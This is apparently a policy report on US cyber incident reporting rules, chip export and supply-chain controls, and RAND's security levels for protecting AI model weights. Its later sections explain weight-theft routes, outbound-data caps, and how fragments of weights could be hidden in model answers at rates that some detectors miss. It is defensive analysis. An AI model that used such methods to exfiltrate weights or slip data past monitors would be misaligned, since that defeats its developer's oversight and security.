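The fourth effect has no minimum severity. An intruder who enters through a tampered software update triggers the duty to report even if nobody can show that data left the network. CISA based this on the history of the law. The SolarWinds attack and the 2021 attack on Kaseya, which managed other companies' computer systems, each reached many organisations through one supplier. The harm to any single victim might look small, but the government needs reports from all of them to see how far the attack has spread.

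An incident must be reported only if it has an actual effect, so a blocked phishing email, a failed login or a virus quarantined by security software does not count. CIP-008, by contrast, has since 2021 required utilities to report some attempts too. A company that shuts down operations to contain ransomware, as Colonial did, still has to report, even though it caused the disruption itself.

### Subpoenas, and no fines for silence

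If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it can ask for information. If the company does not give an adequate answer within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena, and the Justice Department can ask a court to enforce it. The government can also start proceedings to bar the company from federal contracts. Knowingly making a false statement in a report is a crime.

The proposal contains no fine for a late or missing report, whereas a utility that breaks a CIP standard can be fined for each day of the violation. The threat to federal contracts should matter to defence suppliers and large technology companies, but it will mean little to a company that does no business with the government and expects nobody to discover the attack.

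The law also protects companies that report. Regulators cannot base an enforcement action on the contents of a report, the public cannot obtain it through freedom of information requests, and filing one does not waive legal privilege. Congress was trying to remove the fears that made Colonial and other victims slow to approach CISA.

CISA's capacity to use the reports is less certain. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that the agency was said at a congressional hearing on 19 November 2026 to have nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. Six days later, the White House said CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles and planned to hire over 400 more.

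### Objections, and where the final rule stands

CISA received hundreds of comments on the proposal and held town halls in June 2026 to hear more. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that many participants asked CISA to drop the size test. Several said that the definition of an incident would flood the agency with reports of little value. Others thought it risky for CISA to collect so much detail about companies' defences and unfixed weaknesses in one database, which would itself become a target. CISA made no commitments, but repeatedly asked speakers for specific wording.

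The strongest complaint is about overlap. A company can skip the report to CISA if it already sends a similar one to another federal agency on a similar timetable, and if the two agencies have an agreement to share reports. The 2024 proposal named no existing requirement that would qualify. Without those agreements, a hospital could have to report the same attack to CISA and the health department, and a listed company might also have to tell its investors. The law also leaves other agencies' deadlines in place, so a pipeline company would still have to report within 24 hours under TSA's directive, whatever deadline CIRCIA sets.

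Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The draft final text is not public, so companies cannot yet check how much the overlap has shrunk.

Congress had told CISA to finish the rule within 18 months of the proposal, by October 2025. CISA missed that deadline and then a target of September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still open on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and no news of publication had followed by early December. Such reviews can take up to 90 days, in this case until 30 December. The rule should take effect in early 2027, according to National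 Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Until then, reporting to CISA is voluntary for most companies.

### An AI company whose weights are copied

If an intruder copied the weights of an AI company's unreleased model and left, nothing would stop working and customers would notice nothing. The 2024 proposal gives a good idea of how the reporting duty would apply to such a theft, though the final rule may change this.

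The company first has to be in a critical infrastructure sector. None of the 16 sectors is for AI, and the plans that describe them date from around 2015. CISA noted in 2024 that the government had not updated the plans, although it was supposed to do so every four years. An AI developer that sells software services would most naturally belong to the information technology sector. CISA interprets the sectors broadly and says that the overwhelming majority of organisations belong to at least one. It gives law firms, advertising agencies and think tanks as examples of organisations that usually belong to none. A laboratory that only does research and sells nothing might try to argue that it also falls outside the sectors.

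The large frontier developers would then meet the size test, because their revenue is far above $47 million. Developers of any size would also be covered if they knowingly supply information technology to the federal government or sell certain kinds of sensitive software, such as programs designed to run with special privileges on a customer's computers. Some AI agents might fit that description.

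A laboratory with a few dozen researchers, little revenue and no government customers could fall outside all of these tests, even if its model were as capable as a larger rival's. CISA wrote that a company could belong on the list because it holds sensitive intellectual property whose loss would threaten national security, even if the theft could not disrupt any infrastructure. But the tests it then drafted do not cover intellectual property, except where defence contractors handle protected military information.

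The theft caused no disruption or danger to operations, which rules out the second and third effects, but it probably counts as a substantial loss of confidentiality. The proposal says that a large data breach or other "meaningful exfiltration of data" would typically qualify, and its list of likely examples includes someone deliberately copying sensitive data to a flash drive or an online storage account. None of CISA's examples involves a model. The agency would consider the type and volume of the data and the impact of the loss, and a weights file is one of the most valuable things an AI company owns.

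The AI company's duty to report is even clearer if the intruder came in through the cloud company that hosts the weights, because unauthorised access by that route is enough on its own. The cloud company would have to report only if it was itself covered and the attack substantially affected its own systems or business. A theft by someone using a researcher's stolen password, or by an employee who copied the file, would not trigger the fourth effect, so the AI company's duty to report would depend on the loss of confidentiality.

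The 72 hours start when the company reasonably believes that a substantial incident has occurred. For example, an engineer notices an unusually large transfer out of the network on Monday morning. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, the security team finds that the transfer matches the size of the weights file and that the employee whose account made it was asleep at the time. The company now has a reasonable belief, so its report is due by 3 p.m. on Friday, even if it has not identified the thief or confirmed the method. It can report what it knows and add the rest later. A cautious lawyer might count the 72 hours from Monday, because the proposal does not say how much suspicion amounts to belief.

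If a company discovered in October that its weights had been stolen in March, the reporting period would start in October. CIRCIA does not require anyone to monitor outgoing traffic, so a developer with poor monitoring could break no rule and still never learn that its weights had been stolen.

The report would cover the affected systems and their locations, the kind of information taken, the flaws the intruder used and the defences in place. If the thief threatened to publish the weights and the company paid, it would have to report the payment within 24 hours. The public would not learn of the theft from these reports. Some newer AI laws set reporting duties of their own.

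### A chip factory halted by ransomware

A ransomware attack that stops a chip factory is much easier to classify. It disrupts the company's ability to make and deliver goods, and CISA's list of likely examples includes ransomware that locks a company out of its industrial control system. The 72-hour reporting period would normally start within hours, because managers know at once that production has stopped. If the company paid a ransom during that period, it could report the attack and the payment together. If it paid later, it would have 24 hours to add the payment to its earlier report.

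TSMC had a similar disruption in August 2018, when a variant of the WannaCry ransomware spread through its plants in Taiwan after staff connected a new machine without first scanning it for viruses. The company needed about three days to restore full production.

The proposal's test for critical manufacturing applies to companies of any size, but it covers only four industries: primary metals, machinery, electrical equipment and appliances, and transport equipment. Chip factories fall outside the test because the US industry classification groups semiconductors with computers and other electronics. A small chipmaker would therefore not have to report a ransomware attack under this test, although a small maker of washing machines would. The test does cover companies that build the machines used in chip factories, because those machines count as machinery.

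Most chip factories would still be covered under other criteria. A large manufacturer in the information technology sector would meet the size test, and a smaller one could qualify by selling hardware to the federal government or handling protected information for the Defense Department. The gap would mainly affect small, specialised producers.

Location matters more for the supply of AI chips, because TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan. Fein and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the final rule will apply to foreign companies or to infrastructure outside the United States. If it does not, CISA could learn about an attack on TSMC, the attack that matters most to American AI companies, from the news or from Nvidia after chip deliveries are delayed.

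## Supply chain rules for chips and AI suppliers, 2018 to 2026

Governments restrict trade in chips for two reasons. They fear that chips they buy may contain hidden back doors, and that chips their companies sell will strengthen a rival's army or AI industry. Washington limits sales of Nvidia's accelerators to China for the second reason, because the chips are so capable.

Rules against unsafe chips usually apply to the buyer. CIP-013, for example, applies to grid utilities. The European Union, however, has made the maker responsible. Export controls apply to whoever ships the chip.

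### Section 889 and five Chinese equipment makers

Section 889 of the US defence act for 2019, which became law in August 2018, names five Chinese companies: the telecoms equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, the radio maker Hytera, and the security camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. Since August 2019, it has barred federal agencies from buying equipment or services that rely on these companies' products. Since August 2020, it has also barred agencies from signing contracts with any company that uses such products itself. An engineering firm with a Huawei router in its head office could lose its federal contracts, even if the router never carries government data.

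The law binds the agencies, but their contractors do most of the work of complying. Contractors must search their own systems for the equipment, state in each bid whether they use it, and report any they find during a contract within one business day.

A firm can find a Huawei router by reading its label. Chips are harder to trace, because they sit inside other companies' products.

### Section 5949 and Chinese-made chips

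Section 5949 of the 2023 defence act extends the ban to chips from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. According to Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* (2026), the ban also covers their affiliates and applies to off-the-shelf goods. It takes effect on 23 December 2027, five years after Congress passed it.

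From that date, agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include these chips. For critical systems, the ban also covers products that use other products containing the chips. An agency could not buy a ground station for such a system if the station controlled a drone with an SMIC chip, even if the station's own chips came from elsewhere. This example comes from the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), the proposed rule that would implement the ban. The council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, argues that an adversary could add a back door during production and that the flaw becomes much harder to find once the chip is inside a finished product.

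Under the proposed rule, a company must make a reasonable inquiry into where its chips come from before bidding, starting with public information and then asking its suppliers. It must then certify the result. If it finds a banned chip, it must disclose what it knows about the manufacturer, the risks and any alternatives, so that the agency can consider an exception or a waiver. It must also include the same terms in its subcontracts for electronics.

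A contractor that discovers a banned chip after winning the contract has 72 hours to report it. The statute would have allowed up to 60 days, but the FAR Council chose 72 hours to match other federal rules, including CIRCIA. A company that reports a banned chip in another firm's product is protected from civil liability. If the company made the product itself, it is protected only if it can document a thorough effort to find and remove the chips.

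Agencies can keep and repair equipment they already own. Commercial products with no alternative source are exempt until December 2028. According to National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips* (2026), it was unclear at first whether the ban would cover chips that contractors use in their own offices, as Section 889 does for telecoms equipment. The proposal covers only what contractors supply to the government.

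In an AI server, the accelerator is easy to check, since Nvidia's come from TSMC, but the server also contains power controllers, storage drives and network parts from many suppliers, and any of these could include a chip from one of the three named companies. The Commerce Department plans to publish a list of covered companies. It may also list suppliers that have certified their products, and contractors could rely on that list. These measures show who made a chip, not whether it is safe, so they would miss a back door added at a trusted factory.

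The Pentagon keeps a broader list of companies it considers linked to China's military. In June 2026 it added Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest AI developers, according to Mondaq's *Department Of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). A ban on Pentagon purchases from listed companies took effect less than a month later.

### The designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, an American AI developer, a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon acted under section 3252 of the US armed forces code and under a 2018 procurement law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Section 3252 dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks through foreign technology suppliers, and the department's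 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The department must remove Claude from its systems, and contractors may not use it in their work for the department. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the section 3252 designation unlawful, partly because the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the ban still applies. The majority held that the 2018 law, unlike section 3252, does not require a hostile motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The dissenting judge warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor that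 enforces lawful restrictions in good faith. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing.

### China's actions against Micron and Nvidia

China appears to have similar worries about American chips. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can review the security of products that operators of critical infrastructure buy. It opened a review of Micron in March 2023. On 21 May it said that Micron's products had serious security problems and told those operators to stop buying them.

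The duty applied to the Chinese buyers. Micron could still sell to phone makers and other ordinary customers, but it estimated that about half of its revenue from companies headquartered in China was at risk. That half made up a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide sales. The regulator published no technical findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found a real flaw. The decision came seven months after Washington's first broad controls on chip exports to China, and many analysts saw it as retaliation.

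In July 2025, only about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, the regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip and provide evidence. The regulator also cited calls in the US Congress for exported chips to report their location, a feature meant to catch smuggling. Nvidia's security chief replied publicly that building in back doors or remote off switches would be a gift to hackers.

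The regulator did not publish a finding, but officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive said that the company's share of China's accelerator market had fallen from 95% to zero. The episode also showed that the two fears conflict, because a location check that reassures the country selling a chip can look like a back door to the country buying it.

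### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, puts the main duty on the maker, wherever it is based. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including chips sold on their own, if they can connect directly or indirectly to another device or a network.

Some chips face stricter checks than others:

- Processors, microcontrollers and programmable chips with security functions are "important" products. Their makers can assess themselves only if they follow recognised European standards.
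- Tamper-resistant processors and microcontrollers need an outside assessment.
- Secure chips of the type used in bank cards are "critical" products, and the EU can require a security certificate for them.

A data-centre accelerator sold in the EU is covered, but whether it counts as important depends on how its security functions are classified.

Most of the duties start on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to design products securely, avoid selling any with known exploitable flaws, check the parts they buy from others, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Importers and distributors will have to check that the maker has met its obligations. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

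The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also apply to products already on the market. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. Its final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident affecting a product's security, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the fuller notice. Makers send the reports to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, through a shared platform.

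These reports differ from those under CIRCIA, which concern attacks on a company's own systems. If an intruder used a flaw in an accelerator's built-in software to read model weights from a cloud company's data centre, CIRCIA might require the cloud company or the AI developer to report it. The European law would require a report from the chip's maker, which could then warn its other customers.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal, run by ENISA, for incident reports that companies now file separately under several EU laws. The proposal was part of a package to simplify digital rules.

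### Export controls from 2022 to early 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the US export controls on accelerators. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia and AMD "is-informed" letters, which tell a single company that it needs a licence for a named item. On 7 October it issued two sets of general rules, one on advanced chips and supercomputers and the other on equipment for making advanced chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) attributes the controls to the risk that China could use AI models trained on such chips to improve its weapons and surveillance.

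The 2022 rules required a licence for a chip only if it had both high processing power and fast links to other chips. Nvidia soon sold China the A800 and H800, which kept most of the processing power of its best chips but had slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for link speed and set its main threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000.

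BIS also added a test for performance density (processing power per unit of silicon area) to stop companies from getting round the limit with many small, efficient chips. The 2023 rules extended the licensing requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The rules also covered companies with a Chinese parent, wherever those companies were located.

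In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods. Two of the three main producers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, but the US claims authority over some goods made entirely abroad if their makers used American technology or equipment. It used the same claim to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei.

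A January 2025 rule requires chip manufacturers to know their customers in much the same way as exporters do. It came soon after TSMC discovered that processors it had made for another customer had ended up in a Huawei accelerator. Under the rule, a factory or packaging company must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer is trusted or, for example, the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

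The same month, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, set quotas for many countries and, for the first time, controlled the export of some model weights. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) objected that the rule covered mainstream products regardless of how buyers used them or how many they bought. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

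Since then the controls on sales to China have loosened in some respects. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider licences case by case for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is more capable than the H800 it blocked in 2023. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half the volume shipped to US customers, a qualified outside laboratory must check each shipment before export, and the Chinese recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

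### Conditions on CHIPS Act subsidies

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 set aside $39 billion to support chip factories in the United States. Companies that accept the money agree to security conditions that limit their business in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

For ten years, a recipient may not significantly expand its production of advanced chips in those countries. The Commerce Department's final rule, published in September 2023, set the limit at 5% of a plant's capacity. Plants making older types of chip can grow by up to 10%, and a company can build a new one if it mainly serves the local market. Recipients may not do joint research with companies of concern or license sensitive technology to them. Commerce can demand the whole award back from a recipient that breaks the rules.

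Unlike export controls, these conditions apply only to chipmakers that choose to accept US subsidies. They matter most to Samsung and SK hynix, which accepted US awards and have large memory plants in China.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, the controls let Chinese companies rent accelerators in other countries that they could not buy. Dylan Patel, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was one of Oracle's and Google's largest customers for rented chips. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it served Chinese firms.

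In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies could be a red flag for military use. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a general licensing rule followed on 19 November 2026, days after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer.

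The rule requires a licence to ship covered chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 750 H100s) to a restricted company. Restricted companies are those headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo, or with a parent company there. If an operator in Norway planned to rent 1,000 H100s to the Dutch subsidiary of a Beijing company, the supplier would need a licence, even though a shipment to Norway normally needs none.

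The duty falls first on the supplier, which has to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the operator refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Once the chips are installed, the duty can pass to the data centre operator, which needs its own authorisation if it later decides to rent that much capacity to a restricted company. Operators already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes an exemption for computing used only to run commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers.

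The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The rule tightens checks on chip designers, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for designers in Israel that BIS has not already approved. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

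John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule may not close the loophole completely, because its threshold counts capacity at one data centre or at several that share their computing work. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators would apparently stay below the threshold with each one, although training one large model across separate sites would be slow and difficult.

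Enforcement also depends on operators truthfully reporting who owns their customers, often in countries where BIS has few inspectors. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond by restricting imports or adding companies to the Entity List.

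## What it takes to protect model weights: RAND's security levels, 2024 to 2026

Chip controls make it harder to train a powerful model, but they do not protect a finished one from theft. Someone who steals the weights needs only accelerators and a description of the model's architecture to run it, and it may be possible to infer the architecture from the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, whereas running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

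Regulators and AI companies have since used the study's terms, especially its five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes the protection a developer needs against a particular class of attacker.

### How RAND built the scale

The RAND team interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies and six were government security specialists. The others came from the wider security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats.

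The team sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and listed the ways to steal weights. It included a method if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The final list has 38 attack routes in nine categories. An attacker might exploit a software flaw, steal a password, tamper with a supplier's product, bribe an employee or get an accomplice hired. Some routes need no great skill, such as taking a forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly protected machine.

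Experts scored each attack route from 1 to 5 for each group of attackers, based on the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company. They gave an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, and a leading state more than 80%. Since the scores describe one operation, they understate the threat from a persistent attacker. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

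RAND generally placed each protection at the lowest security level meant to stop attackers who could use the route it blocks. Eight attack routes were feasible only for state-level attackers, so the defences against those routes appear at SL4 or SL5.

The scores are least certain at the upper end of the scale. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed about states, whose best operations rarely become public. RAND set each score roughly in the middle of the experts' opinions and warned that the scores probably underestimate the threat.

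### The five levels and the attackers they should stop

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, software updates, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logged access, outside security tests |
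| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few central stores, software that makes copying difficult, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside connection, very few trusted suppliers |

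A standard operation at SL4 is one that a leading state can mount more than 100 times a year. SL5 is for the few operations that such a state cares about most. RAND also recommended independent layers of defence, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that a single failure would not expose the weights.

Each security level combines the two kinds of rule found in other industries. It sets a result, stopping a certain type of attacker, and lists fairly prescriptive measures. RAND offered the lists as guidance and expected companies to adapt them.

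The levels also do not cover sabotage of a model during training or theft of its training methods, which an engineer can memorise. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later proposed a separate five-level scale for protecting such methods, based on 44 attack routes. Its main protection is compartmentalisation, which means telling each employee only what their work requires.

### Few copies, few people and protected hardware

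RAND's 2024 advice to developers began with keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. Every extra copy gives a thief another target. Limiting copies is hard for a company that serves customers from many data centres.

The next step is to reduce the number of people who can access the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought a model could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Better software makes the cut more practical, because researchers rarely need to read the whole file. A developer can give them a tool that runs experiments on the model without handing over the weights. The developer can also require two people to approve the most sensitive actions.

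Those measures do little to protect the weights from the cloud company whose administrators control the machines. Confidential computing is meant to do that by running the model in a protected area of the chip and keeping the data encrypted outside it, so an administrator who copied the machine's memory would get nothing usable. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technique was worth pursuing, but it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024. It still ranked fourth in importance when Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 specialists what the field most needed.

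Staff vetting matters because an employee may already have the access that an outsider would have to steal. RAND's security level 2 (SL2) does not cover insiders. At SL3 a company needs a programme to detect insider threats, and at SL4 it also occasionally tests employees' integrity and vets its investors.

RAND said in 2024 that developers had not widely adopted its priority measures, but that all of them were feasible within a year.

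### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can move it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. A security team that needed an hour to investigate an alarm would be too late to stop the transfer.

A cap on the data leaving a data centre slows theft. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, an intruder who uses the whole allowance needs 100 days to take the file. At one gigabyte a day the theft takes 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months, and by then the model may be out of date. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, the limit holds whatever method the attacker uses, because it covers all outgoing data.

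The same cap also restricts customers. One gigabyte holds about 170 million English words, enough for roughly 550,000 answers of 300 words, and a popular service sends far more. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate use, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm customers.

Compression eases the conflict, because text can be compressed much more than weights can. If a data centre compressed its answers to a quarter of their original size, it could serve four times as many customers under the same cap, while a thief would gain little from compressing the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests a stricter arrangement for the most capable models, in which they would only answer questions from a weaker model, within a tight limit on data, and the weaker model would write the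 full reply to the customer.

Caps on outgoing data work best when there are few copies of the model. If ten data centres held it and each could send out one gigabyte a day, an intruder in all ten could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 100 days. The developer must also move new weights from its training cluster to the data centres that serve customers, and those transfers need a separate, closely guarded channel. A network cap cannot stop a person from carrying out the weights on a one-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket, so RAND's higher levels include guards, searches and bans on personal devices.

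A patient intruder could also hide pieces of the file in the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which names Anthropic as a company that limits outgoing data, recommends matching every message that leaves a server to an incoming request. A developer can also check whether the model would have produced the answers being sent. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested such a check on four models. The check can run after every response while keeping the chance of a false alarm below a set level. It quickly caught crude attempts but failed to detect some careful ones within 250 responses.

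The attempts it missed carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, copying one terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens. Checks like this could make stealing a whole model very slow, but they would not stop someone from smuggling out a password.

### The SL3 standard of August 2026

The 2024 lists named many measures in only a few words, such as "insider threat program". RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, gives companies a more detailed standard with 262 security controls.

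RAND adapted its SL3 controls from Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for federal computer systems. FedRAMP draws on the same catalogue, so large cloud companies already know much of it. RAND selected controls to address 31 attack routes that it rated as highly feasible, with a focus on the criminals and insiders that SL3 is meant to stop.

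A company can introduce the controls in stages, and RAND expects the work to take six to 12 months. Infrastructure regulation is usually slower. The power grid standard CIP-003-11 took almost three and a half years to go from NERC's review to FERC's approval, before any utility had to comply. RAND's standard is voluntary, so it did not need a ballot or a regulator's consent.

The timetable may be optimistic. In 2024 RAND thought companies could adopt its priority measures within a year, but more than two years later the leading developers were still at or just below SL3.

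### Work on SL4 and SL5

SL4 is a much larger step because the defender can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the most sensitive points. For example, the limit on outgoing data has to be built into a device that an intruder cannot reprogram. RAND warned that SL4 might change how companies set up data centres and would reduce productivity and convenience more than the lower levels.

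In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing products. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a company would have to start now to reach it. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and skilled staff, which take years to plan. Its 43 controls, in ten families, are also based on the NIST catalogue and are meant to protect against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. A developer that waits until it needs SL5 may be left with data centres that are expensive to rebuild.

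RAND has become more optimistic about one narrow use, running finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for SL5 data centers that could be built today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components. It requires limited connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A commercial service with millions of users and frequent updates would be hard to run under those limits.

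FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, except for classified sites, existing data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaked electromagnetic signals, which a sophisticated spy can read from outside a machine. Monitoring tools designed for office networks may also not keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster. Stopping the cluster to investigate something suspicious wastes expensive computing time.

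The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted also wanted a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights, which they ranked eighth in importance. The most important item in their ranking was a national strategy to deter theft or sabotage by other states. Several of the paper's recommendations could benefit companies that employ some of its contributors, such as Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked the reviewers to look for bias.

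### What developers say about their security in 2026

Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) that no company met SL3. Security has improved since then. In *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), the newsletter attacksurfaceai judged frontier developers to be broadly at SL3.

The most specific public evidence on security at OpenAI and Anthropic is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that security assessments had placed both companies at or just below SL3. That rating suggests the companies can withstand conventional attacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by advanced states. Brianna Rosen, a former senior official at the US National Security Council, told the Financial Times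 that neither company fully met even SL3, and that defending against a state such as China required much more.

Neither company publicly claimed a higher level in response. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic said defending the most powerful models against states was a national security problem that required more investment and help from government. It had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened limits on the computers it uses for development, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*.

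Anthropic's published policy uses its own scale, which is easy to confuse with RAND's. Its ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect weights against most attackers. In 2025 NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that the company sweeps its offices for hidden surveillance devices, which RAND also recommends at SL3. The 2026 version of the policy keeps the ASL-3 protections and names RAND's SL4 as a goal for the industry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic did not commit to meeting that goal unilaterally.

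Google DeepMind's framework links security to what a model can do. An earlier review by the blog AI Lab Watch found that the framework recommended protection from about SL2 to about SL4, with SL4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. The blog criticised the framework because these were only recommendations and outsiders had no way to check them.

Outside checks remain the weak point, because the public cannot examine the assessments behind the December ratings and a company's own description of its defences is hard to test. Full publication would help attackers, but an auditor could confirm that a company meets a level without revealing how. The specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, called for independent evaluators to have access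 to developers' internal systems.

### Known leaks, distillation and Khanna's letters

RAND identified one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and a copy appeared online about a week later. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's network, because the developer had already given the weights to outsiders.

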